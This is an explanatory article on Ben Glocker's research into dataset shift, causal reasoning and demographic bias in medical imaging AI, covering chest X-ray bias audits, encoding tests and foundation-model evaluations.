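# Ben Glocker's research on bias, causality and robustness in medical imaging AI

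## Ben Glocker's group and its first step: describing how the data arose

Ben Glocker is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who works on machine learning for medical scans, such as programs that learn from examples to find a tumour on an MRI scan or pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Much of his group's research concerns models that match specialists on their developers' data but do worse at another hospital, on another make of scanner, or for some groups of patients. Since 2020 the group has published a series of papers on why this happens, how to detect it and what developers and hospitals can do about it.

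Glocker earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, spent three years at Microsoft Research in Cambridge and joined Imperial College London as a lecturer in 2013. According to his Imperial staff profile, he is now Professor in Machine Learning for Imaging, co-leads the Biomedical Image Analysis Group, leads the HeartFlow-Imperial Research Team and is Knowledge Transfer Lead of CHAI, a publicly funded hub for research on causality in healthcare AI. According to a longer Imperial biography, he also sat on the AI Task Group of the UK National Screening Committee, which advised the government on using AI in screening programmes.

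He also holds a research chair in the "safe deployment" of medical imaging AI, named after the Royal Academy of Engineering and the company Kheiron Medical Technologies. According to the Academy's *Research Chairs and Senior Research Fellowships 2022-23*, the chair's purpose is to build safeguards that monitor performance, analyse bias and automatically detect failures.

Kheiron made Mia, a program that helps radiologists read screening mammograms. Glocker had advised the company since its founding in 2016. In *Dr. Ben Glocker, One of the World's Top Researchers in Machine Learning*, Kheiron Medical Technologies (2021) announced that he would become its Head of Machine Learning Research while on sabbatical from Imperial. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir and colleagues, 2023), an international guideline that Glocker co-wrote, lists him as an employee of both Kheiron and HeartFlow. In 2024, Kheiron became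 part of DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the American imaging provider RadNet. Glocker's current profile lists no job there, though the chair still has the company's name.

Glocker and Kheiron's co-founder Peter Kecskemethy also co-authored *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025). The team ran Kheiron's software over 306,839 past screening cases and found that simulated workflows using it were statistically no worse than two human readers in every subgroup they examined.

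HeartFlow, a Californian company, builds 3D models of the coronary arteries from scans to find blockages. In March 2018 it announced a research agreement with Imperial (HeartFlow, 2018). According to Imperial College London's *HeartFlow collaboration brings personalised heart disease diagnosis closer*, Glocker and his colleague Daniel Rueckert would lead the work, a company team would move into the college, and HeartFlow would pay for extra research posts. The arrangement continues, and a recent Heartflow job advertisement offers a research scientist a joint visiting appointment in Glocker's lab. Public funders also support the group. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the European Research Council and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council alongside the Kheiron chair.

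### How developers train and score an image classifier

An image classifier takes in a scan and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the patient is to have a given condition. It uses a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with a collection of scans with known answers, or labels, and split it into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, step by step, so that the scores move closer to the labels. They use the validation set to check progress during training and to catch overfitting, where the network memorises its examples and learns little that carries over to new ones. They should use the test set only once training is over. If they keep adjusting the model in response to test results, the test score makes the model look better than it is.

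To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold. Suppose that a test set has 100 patients with pneumonia and 900 without, and that at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags 80 of those with pneumonia and 90 of those without. Its true positive rate (TPR), which doctors call sensitivity, is 80%. Its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%, and its specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia it does not flag, is 90%. Lowering the threshold catches more pneumonia but also raises more false alarms, so both rates go up.

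The AUC, or area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, covers all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raised every score by 0.1, the AUC would not change, but the false positive rate at the old threshold could rise steeply.

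All of these figures describe the test set, and they apply to future patients only if those patients and their scans resemble it. Much of the group's work starts from the ways future patients and scans may differ.

### Causal diagrams

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) proposed that developers write down how their data came about before choosing a method. According to the blog post *Causality in predictive analytics*, the group took up the idea in the summer of 2018, while reading *The Book of Why*, Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's popular account of causal reasoning.

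A causal diagram describes how the data arose. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the likelihood of B, all else being equal. The arrows may not form a loop. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and a strong one, because it rules out any direct effect.

In the paper's running example, sunlight damages skin cells, and this damage can lead to skin cancer. Cell damage is a *mediator* between sunlight and cancer, so once a doctor knows how damaged the cells are, knowing about the sunlight doesn't help predict cancer. Sunlight also raises vitamin D. This makes it a *confounder*, a common cause that makes vitamin D levels and cell damage correlated although neither affects the other. Genetic predisposition can also contribute to cell damage, which makes the damage a *collider*, a common effect of sunlight and genes. Sunlight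 and genes are unrelated in the general population, but they are related among people with damaged skin, because someone in that group who has had little sun probably has the genes.

Much of the paper's argument depends on a principle that causal theorists call the independence of cause and mechanism. If A causes B, then how often each value of A occurs gives no information about how A produces B. In symbols, P(A) carries no information about P(B | A), the probability of B given A.

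### Does the image cause the label, or the label the image?

The model has to predict a label Y from an image X. The task is *causal* if the image causes the label (X → Y) and *anticausal* if the label causes the image (Y → X), in which case the model predicts the cause from its effect.

Castro and colleagues distinguish causal from anticausal tasks by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. When a radiologist outlines a prostate tumour on an MRI scan (a task known as segmentation), altering the pixels would alter the outline, so the task is causal. Predicting biopsy-confirmed melanoma from a photograph of a skin lesion is anticausal, because the cancer shaped the lesion's appearance and editing the photograph would not change the biopsy result. If a dermatologist instead labels the same photographs "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking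 at them, the task is causal.

The test is hard to apply in some cases. Labels that software extracts from radiology reports seem to be based on the image, but the radiologist may have relied on blood tests that were more informative than the scan. An experienced reader's diagnoses may agree so closely with biopsy results that they could be treated as the patient's true disease status. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state which answer they have assumed.

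### Five kinds of dataset shift

The direction of the causal arrow determines which kinds of dataset shift can occur between the lab and the clinic. The paper adds another variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the scan, X, measures imperfectly. A causal task forms the chain Z → X → Y, so the joint probability of all the variables splits into the factors P(Z), P(X | Z) and P(Y | X). An anticausal task forms the chain Y → Z → X, with factors P(Y), P(Z | Y) and P(X | Z). Each kind of dataset shift is a change in one factor, and because both chains share P(X | Z), there are five kinds in all.

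| Shift | Task | What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(Z), the range of anatomies | Different ages or ethnicities | Often none needed, if training covered the new range |
| Annotation | Causal | P(Y \| X), how people label a given image | Trainees in place of senior radiologists | Relabelling |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | P(Y), how common the disease is | A specialist clinic against mass screening | Reweighting, if the new prevalence is known |
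| Manifestation | Anticausal | P(Z \| Y), how the disease alters the body | A disease that takes a different physical form elsewhere | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Either | P(X \| Z), how anatomy becomes an image | Another scanner or protocol | Harmonising images, adapting the model |

Population shift is in theory the mildest shift, because the rule that links image to label stays the same and a model that has learned it properly remains valid. A model too simple to capture the rule will fit it best where the training data were dense. Developers can compensate by weighting each training image by its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. This requires images from the new setting, and it cannot help with anatomy that the training set never contained.

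Annotation and manifestation shift are the hardest to correct. If two hospitals grade the same scan differently, a model trained on one hospital's grades will reproduce them at the other, and no formula can correct for this without some account of how the grading policies differ. Acquisition shift has the most available methods, including aligning scans, standardising their brightness and training networks to use features that don't depend on the scanner. Castro and colleagues warn that this last approach, a form of domain adaptation, can do harm if the disease is also more common at one site than the other.

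Prevalence shift is the easiest to follow with numbers. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, tested on 1,000 patients of whom half have the disease. It flags 450 of the 500 sick patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. Now move it to a clinic where 5% are ill. It flags 45 of 50 sick patients and 95 of 950 healthy ones, and a positive result is right 45 times in 140, or about 32%. With π for prevalence, the general formula is

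share of positives that are right = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

Prevalence is even lower in real screening. In the mammography studies covered by the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, between 0.64% and 1.22% of cases had cancer. At 1% prevalence, about 8% of the same model's positive results would be correct. Its TPR, FPR and AUC would be unchanged, so a developer who monitored only those would miss the drop in precision.

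The scores are simple to correct when the new prevalence is known. Odds of 9 to 1 in a population that is half sick become 9 × (5/95), or about 0.47 to 1, in a population that is 5% sick, which gives the same 32%. This works only if sick patients look the same in both populations, and healthy patients do too. The correction changes what a score means but not how patients are ranked, so the model gets no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

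Real projects usually involve more than one shift. In the paper's prostate example, a team trains a model on research scans, mostly of younger patients, from a high-resolution MRI machine with a 3-tesla (3 T) magnet, and clinics then use the model on scans from ordinary 1.5 T machines. The images differ in quality (acquisition shift), and the patients differ in age, and so in the size and look of the prostate (population shift). Together the two shifts can produce confounding. Magnet strength correlates with age, and age with cancer risk, so a model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. This requires training data with some scans of each quality, which a team would have if it pooled research and clinic scans. Where ages vary between sites, Castro and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient's age along with the image, which blocks the path from site through age to image.

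### Who gets into the dataset

Data can be misleading even when the development and clinical patients come from the same population, if some patients were more likely than others to be included in the dataset. Castro and colleagues treat this sample selection separately because the distortion comes from how the team collected the data rather than from the underlying process that produced them.

The effect of selection depends on what drove it. Discarding blurred scans acts like acquisition shift. Recruiting by diagnosis acts like prevalence shift, and so do some routine training techniques such as balancing the classes or training a segmentation network only on scan patches that contain a lesion. Doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied moles does not represent moles in general.

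A more serious problem arises when the image and the label both affect selection, which makes selection a collider. For example, an archive might keep every cancer case but discard poor-quality scans of healthy people. Blur and cancer may be unrelated among all patients, but every blurred scan in the archive shows a cancer, so a model will learn that blur means cancer. Correcting this requires knowing how the scans were selected, which the archive may not record.

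### Do unlabelled images help with outlining?

The paper's most contested claim concerns the shortage of labelled images, which nearly every project faces. Expert labels are expensive and unlabelled scans are plentiful, so many teams use semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. This approach relies on assumptions about how images are distributed. The survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) lists among them the cluster assumption, which holds that images in the same dense group probably share a label. Unlabelled scans can then show where the gaps between groups are, and a good decision boundary runs through those gaps.

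Unlabelled images provide information only about P(X). In a causal task, P(X) carries no information about P(Y | X), which the model has to learn, because of the independence of cause and mechanism. Segmentation is a causal task because the annotator produces the outline from the image. The model learns to imitate the annotator, and unannotated scans add nothing about how annotators work. Castro and colleagues therefore saw "very little hope" that segmentation could fundamentally benefit from unlabelled images. Unlabelled images might help when the label is biopsy-confirmed cancer, because the disease causes the image's appearance.

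Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) made this argument in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, where they also looked at how semi-supervised regression had performed on standard prediction problems. The method reduced the error on all seven datasets they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give with seven datasets). It usually made little improvement on nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). These results are suggestive, but the samples are small, the researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and finding an effect in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference.

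Castro and colleagues called their conclusion "possibly controversial" and said they knew of no systematic comparison of causal and anticausal tasks in medical imaging. They also noted that, even in a causal task, unlabelled data can stabilise an imperfect model and may reduce the number of labels it needs to reach a given accuracy.

In most later segmentation experiments, unlabelled images have helped. *Semi-supervised learning and integration of multi-sequence MR-images for carotid vessel wall* (2025) cites a review in which every family of semi-supervised methods improved segmentation when the number of labelled samples stayed the same. In *Uncertainty-aware Cross-training for Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), a method with labels for 10% of the images performed comparably across seven tasks to standard networks with labels for all of them (U-Net for 2D images, V-Net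 for 3D volumes). In *A Semi-Supervised Framework for Breast Ultrasound Segmentation with Training-Free Pseudo-Label Generation* (2026), a method with 2.5% of the labels reached a Dice score of 75.75%, against 74.81% for a U-Net with every label. Dice measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, from 0 to 100%.

So the pessimistic reading, that a team with few outlines should not use its unlabelled scans, has not held up. It is harder to say whether the theory is wrong. Castro and colleagues had already conceded that unlabelled scans can reduce the number of labels needed. The breast ultrasound method also takes its first rough outlines from prompts about how lesions look, which brings in knowledge from outside the unlabelled scans, and comparing a new design with a plain U-Net mixes the effect of the data with that of the design. A better test would keep one network,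 add labels in stages and see whether the advantage of unlabelled images disappears. The principle may also fit outlining badly, because annotators trace organs and lesions, the same structures that recur as regular patterns across unlabelled scans. The images and the annotators' habits may therefore lack the independence that the argument assumes.

Castro and colleagues also give a warning that applies to both kinds of task, citing a 2018 study by Oliver and colleagues in which semi-supervised learning made classification worse when the labelled and unlabelled sets held different mixes of classes. A team that adds routine hospital scans to a research dataset full of cancers creates this mismatch. Data augmentation, which makes new training examples by altering labelled ones, avoids the causal objection because each new image has a label. A developer who mirrors a scan, for example, also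 mirrors its tumour outline.

### Where the arrows come from

All of this depends on drawing the right diagram, and data alone often cannot show which one is right. For example, a hospital may have records of scans and of radiologists' decisions to refer patients for biopsy. The joint probability of scan A and referral B equals P(A) × P(B | A), and it also equals P(B) × P(A | B). Both factorisations fit the records perfectly, however many there are. People know that the scan led to the referral because they know that reversing the decision would leave the scan unchanged. An experiment that manipulated one and then the other could confirm this, but hospital archives don't contain one.

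Recording more variables helps only partly. A collider produces a different pattern of statistical dependence from a mediator, but a mediator and a common cause can produce identical patterns, and an unrecorded cause may be undetectable in the data. Castro and colleagues therefore tell researchers to start with the history of the dataset (who annotated it, which scanners were used and which inclusion rules applied) and to publish the causal diagram so that others can dispute it.

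The difficulty remains. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 82 studies that used causal ideas to transfer models from one setting to another, and they still list uncertain diagrams and hidden confounders among the unsolved problems. They add that most of the field still judges its methods by measures such as Dice and AUC, which do not directly test whether the causal assumptions are true.

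## Checking chest X-ray models for demographic bias

Dataset shift can occur between groups of patients in one hospital as well as between hospitals. Patients of different sexes or races may differ in age, how often they have a disease and how accurately doctors diagnose them. A bias audit compares a model's error rates across these groups, and all of these differences affect the comparison. Glocker's group developed its audit method after a prominent study found that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in women, Black patients and other under-served groups.

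### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a standard image network on three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. One label, "no finding", applies when a scan has none of the listed diseases, so a false positive on this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. The team used the false positive rate for "no finding" to measure underdiagnosis, with a single threshold for all patients.

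On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for those on low incomes. The rate was even higher in some combined groups, and was higher in Hispanic women than in white women, for example. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. On the third dataset, from a research hospital with selective admissions, the rates were highest for men and the over-80s, though the figure for the over-80s was based on very few images.

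The groups whose disease the models missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Random errors would have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively classifying these patients as healthy. The labels came from doctors' reports, and doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. The team argued that the models could be amplifying this bias.

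Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not support that conclusion. Their main objection was that the original team had split off the test data at random from the same collections as the training data, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels.

Suppose two groups each have 100 sick patients, and doctors recorded 20 of those in the second group as healthy. A model that copies the doctors' mistakes will also label those 20 as healthy. It makes no errors when scored against the same records, so it looks fair. A model that detects disease in all 200 patients looks unfair, because its results differ from the records for 20 people, all in the second group.

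In this example, however, the accurate model would seem to raise too many false alarms in the second group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found the opposite, so mislabelling of this kind does not explain their result by itself. Differences in age and disease fit it better. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of White women over 40 and 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40 the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. A model may learn that young-looking chests are usually healthy and give them all higher "no finding" scores, including those of sick patients. At a shared threshold, it will then miss more disease in young patients and raise fewer false alarms. (Prevalence shift alone would change neither rate.)

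The remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues noted that adjusting thresholds can correct for population and prevalence shift but not for systematic mislabelling. They also pointed out that software had extracted the labels from radiology reports. When checked against radiologists on CheXpert, the software's "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 (1 is perfect). They did not suggest that the models were fair.

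Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that disease rates differed between groups and that the labels might be biased. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates were still desirable, because a missed diagnosis disadvantages the patient whatever its cause. They also gave reasons against separate thresholds for each group: thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups, their number multiplies with each added characteristic, and self-reported race has no clear boundaries.

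*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critique, and the original team replied to both in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), the team agreed with several points, including those about prevalence shift, training on biased data and the labelling software. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use. The gap they measured is therefore still valid, but their experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the models.

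### The audit, step by step

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the gap came from differences between the patients. They used 127,118 scans from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR. White patients accounted for more than three-quarters of the scans in each dataset, and Black patients for 7% and 19% respectively. Black patients were also younger on average, by five to eight years in CheXpert and two to five in MIMIC-CXR.

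The team trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, to detect 14 conditions. They focused on "no finding" and on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.20 across all patients, then calculated the true and false positive rates for each race and sex at that threshold.

They also reported Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. If both rates are higher in one group by the same amount, J is the same in both groups. The model then separates sick from healthy patients about equally well in both, but the shared threshold leads to fewer missed cases and more false alarms in the group with the higher rates.

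Next they built new test sets by drawing scans from the original ones, with repeats allowed, so that the races had equal numbers of scans and similar ages and disease rates. The model did not change. The table gives the rates on the original test set and then on the resampled one.

| Label | Dataset | FPR, Black patients | FPR, White patients | TPR, Black patients | TPR, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
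| No finding | CheXpert | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| No finding | MIMIC-CXR | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | CheXpert | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| Pleural effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.85 |

For "no finding", the gap in false positives disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from 0.06 to 0.01 on MIMIC-CXR. This supports the view that differences in the groups' make-up caused most of the gap. Age probably mattered more than prevalence, but the team adjusted for both at once, so it could not separate their effects.

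The gap for pleural effusion mostly remained after resampling. The models detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients on CheXpert, and 80% and 85% on MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models were worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, with a Youden's J of 0.54 for Black patients and 0.57 for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, J was 0.64 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients, so the gap there comes from where the shared threshold falls. A missed effusion is just as bad for the patient, but a developer could fix this gap by moving the threshold.

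The team also swapped the training sets, since a bias learned from one hospital's data should change when a model is trained on the other's. The "no finding" FPR for Black patients stayed the same, at 0.23 on CheXpert's test set and 0.25 on MIMIC-CXR's, whichever dataset the model had trained on. This again suggests that the disparity came from the test patients. However, both datasets come from American hospitals, have mostly White patients and use the same kind of labelling software, so swapping them would not reveal a bias they share.

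Resampling cannot correct wrong labels, because it changes only how often each scan appears in the test set. If doctors had recorded some sick Black patients as healthy, the balanced test set would still contain those errors, possibly repeated several times. Fixing them would require re-reading the scans or checking the labels against other clinical evidence.

Resampling also repeats scans without adding new patients. The CheXpert test set had only 312 "no finding" scans from Black patients. After resampling, the 95% confidence interval for their true positive rate narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82, which almost certainly understates the uncertainty.

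An audit needs to report results on both the balanced and the original test sets. The balanced set helps to locate the cause of a gap, while the original set better reflects the patients a hospital actually treats. On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the model classified 25% of sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of sick White patients.

### Why encoding does not prove use

The remaining gap for effusion raised the question of whether the models were using race to make their predictions. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) had shown that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from scans, which radiologists had thought almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

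The researchers could not find out how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. Masking the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases one-ninth of an X-ray was enough, and the networks still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the researchers could not identify them as X-rays.

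Gichoya and colleagues also tested whether models trained only to detect disease had learned to recognise race. Glocker's group calls this test SPLIT, for "supervised prediction layer information test". A network turns a scan into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer weighs these to make a prediction. In SPLIT, researchers train a network to detect disease, freeze everything except the final layer, and train a new final layer to predict race. If the new layer can predict race, the features contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues found that it could, and warned that models might be using this information in diagnosis.

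Glocker and colleagues argued that a high SPLIT score for an attribute does not show that the model uses it, and illustrated the point with coloured shapes. In their example, each object has two features, x₁ and x₂. It is orange if x₁ + x₂ is positive and blue if not, and it is a cross if x₁ − x₂ is positive and a circle if not. A colour classifier needs both features but uses only their sum, which does not reveal the shape. A new final layer could still calculate the difference between the same two features and identify every shape correctly. SPLIT would therefore give a perfect score for shape, even though shape played no part in classifying colour.

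In other cases colour and shape are correlated, for instance if nearly all crosses are orange. A classifier for one then also partly predicts the other. SPLIT gives a high score here too, so a high score doesn't show whether the model uses the information or only encodes it harmlessly. A score near chance is more informative, because a model cannot use information that its features lack.

To test this on X-rays, the team applied SPLIT to four networks. On CheXpert, a disease model trained on all patients identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, and one trained only on White patients scored 0.79. A network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, also scored 0.78. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67. The disease model's score is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from diagnosing patients. The results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90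 for all but the random network.

One of the group's two further checks was multitask learning, in which a single network learns to predict disease, sex and race together. If race were useful for detecting disease, this network should have detected disease better, but its AUC on CheXpert was 0.86 for both labels, against 0.87 for the ordinary model. If the ordinary model had already been making full use of race, its SPLIT score for race should have been close to the multitask network's, but it was about 0.17 lower on average.

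For the other check, the team directly examined the 1,024 features that the network produces for each scan. They used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the features vary most. They then plotted 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group, and looked for demographic groups that separated along the same direction as disease. In the ordinary model, patients showed no obvious pattern by sex or race, but younger patients clustered with those labelled "no finding".

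Statistical tests found some smaller differences, including in the pleural effusion scores of Black patients. Glocker and colleagues reported no strong evidence that the models used race, directly or indirectly, but said their methods could miss weak links.

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a model encodes a characteristic such as age and see whether its fairness changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They added a second output to a disease model and rewarded or penalised the network, to varying degrees, for features that reveal the characteristic. For each task, they trained 125 models and tested whether those that encoded the characteristic more strongly were also less fair.

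How strongly a model encoded age was, alone, a poor guide to its fairness. Brown and colleagues trained some models to detect effusion on data in which sick and healthy patients had similar ages, and others on data in which the sick patients were about 11 years older. Among models that encoded age equally well, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data. In a skin model that detected acne less often in older patients, changing how strongly the model encoded age did not significantly affect fairness.

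They did, however, find a shortcut based on race in models that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert scans. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a rank correlation of 0.469), and some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original. Finding no shortcut for one condition therefore does not rule one out for another, even on the same dataset.

### Foundation models

The models in these studies learned to detect disease from labelled scans. Developers now often start from a foundation model, which is a network trained on a large and varied collection of images so that it can be adapted to many tasks. Any bias in the foundation model could pass into every product built on it.

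In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited an early foundation model for chest X-rays. Its developers had trained it on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Users could send it an image and receive the features it extracted, but the weights were private. Glocker's group compared it with the CheXpert disease model from their previous audit.

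The team first used a resampled test set to compare the features of four pairs of subgroups (men and women, and each pairing of White, Asian and Black patients) along the three main directions of variation. Of these 12 comparisons, 10 showed a statistically significant difference in the foundation model and 4 in the baseline. By the group's own argument, such differences in features are evidence that a model encodes demographic information, but they don't show that its diagnoses cause harm.

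The evidence of harm came from a separate test, in which the team trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the foundation model's features and compared Youden's J for each subgroup with that classifier's average. J was 6.8–7.8% below average for women on "no finding" and 10.7–11.6% below average for Black patients on pleural effusion. These differences are relative, so if the average J were 0.50, a subgroup 10.7% below it would have a J of about 0.45. The baseline had smaller gaps and performed better overall. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the foundation model might be unsafe for clinical use.

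The audit showed that the foundation model, used as its developers offered it, had larger gaps than a conventional alternative, but it could not establish that pretraining caused them. All of the baseline's weights had adapted to CheXpert, while the foundation model's stayed frozen, and the two had also been trained on different images by different methods. The team acknowledged that freezing might explain part of the difference, and that they knew too little about the training data to trace the biases to a source. Fine-tuning both models on CheXpert would have been a fairer comparison, but it wasn't possible because the foundation model's weights were private.

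In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly studied CheXzero, a model that learned from scans paired with written reports. Given a written prompt about a condition, it scores how well a scan matches the prompt. On 666 CheXpert images labelled by radiologists, it matched or outperformed three other radiologists at detecting three conditions, including pleural effusion. But the rate of missed disease differed more between groups, such as Black and white patients, for CheXzero than for the radiologists.

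This comparison avoids two of the problems in the 2021 dispute. Experts, rather than software, labeled the scans, and the radiologists read the same scans as the model, so differences between the patients cannot easily explain why the model's gaps were larger. However, the sample was small, at 666 images, especially for combined groups such as Black women. Some of the reported p-values are below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small to come directly from that many images. They probably come from comparing repeated resamples of the images, so they are a poor measure of how certain the result is.

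Yang and colleagues also found that CheXzero's features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92 and Black race with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists guessed race barely better than chance. They suggested that this encoding might drive the gaps. However, their test is essentially SPLIT, and the ImageNet network also scored 0.78 on CheXpert.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding, use and performance gaps separately. They used 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images and nine models, including CheXzero. To measure use, they tested the six models that had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR. They removed the part of each model's features that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic, then retrained the disease classifier and recorded how much its AUC fell.

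| Characteristic | Encoding (AUC for predicting it) | Use (fall in disease AUC after removal) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the 24 characteristics tested, sex was the easiest to predict but had almost no effect on diagnosis. Heart failure had the largest effect, though it was harder to predict. The classifiers depended most on characteristics with a strong statistical link to the disease being diagnosed, and the strength of this link explained about half of the variation in how much they depended on each one.

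When Kim and colleagues removed race from the features, the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. It widened to 0.079 when they also removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation. Part of this gap is probably noise, because picking the best and worst of four groups exaggerates chance differences, and average AUC across all the conditions was nearly equal, at 0.752–0.767. The gaps were larger at a fixed threshold, where false positive rates differed by 0.14–0.17 across race and age groups, so an audit that reported only AUC would have understated them.

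These results are consistent with the group's argument that finding demographic information in a model's features does not prove that the model uses it, but they do not rule out that it does. The method removes only linear information, and a more flexible network could still predict sex and race from the altered features with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The main results also come from a single hospital and from frozen features. Developers commonly fine-tune a model before deployment, which changes the features, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether their findings would still hold.

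## Choosing whether and how to correct a bias

An audit can show that a model misses more disease in one group than in another, but a developer can't tell from the gap alone how to close it. The developer could rebalance or relabel the training data, or train the model to ignore group membership, but a remedy that doesn't fit the cause of the gap can leave patients worse off. Charles Jones, then a doctoral student in Glocker's group, led three papers on how to choose a remedy.

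### Three sources of dataset bias

A badly trained model can treat groups unequally even when its data are sound. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, set that problem aside and asked what a perfect model would learn from a biased dataset. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2024.

In their causal diagrams, Z is the patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly. Y is the label that records this condition, perhaps wrongly, and A is the patient's subgroup. The image consists of X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that reflect the subgroup. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z might be the lesion and X_A the colour of the skin around it.

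A dataset meets their "no-bias" criterion if the subgroup features add nothing to the prediction once a model has the disease features:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

A causal path from A to Z, X_Z or Y breaks this rule, and each path produces a different kind of bias. The paper gives a fair and an unfair example of each. The three biases correspond to the prevalence, manifestation and annotation shifts in the group's 2020 paper, but occur between subgroups of one dataset.

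| Disparity | Path | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A → Z | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to the dermatology clinics that supply the data |
| Presentation | A → X_Z | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Doctors in some areas refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
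| Annotation | A → Y | Doctors consider age when deciding between osteoporosis and similar diseases | Labelling software reads radiology reports less accurately in one language than in another |

### Fair and unfair differences

Jones and colleagues propose three steps: identify the disparity, decide whether it is fair, and only then choose a remedy and a metric. To judge fairness, they suggest imagining an unbiased clinic and asking whether the difference would still exist there. A known biological mechanism is a reason to think it would. They also recommend consulting a medical ethicist at this step.

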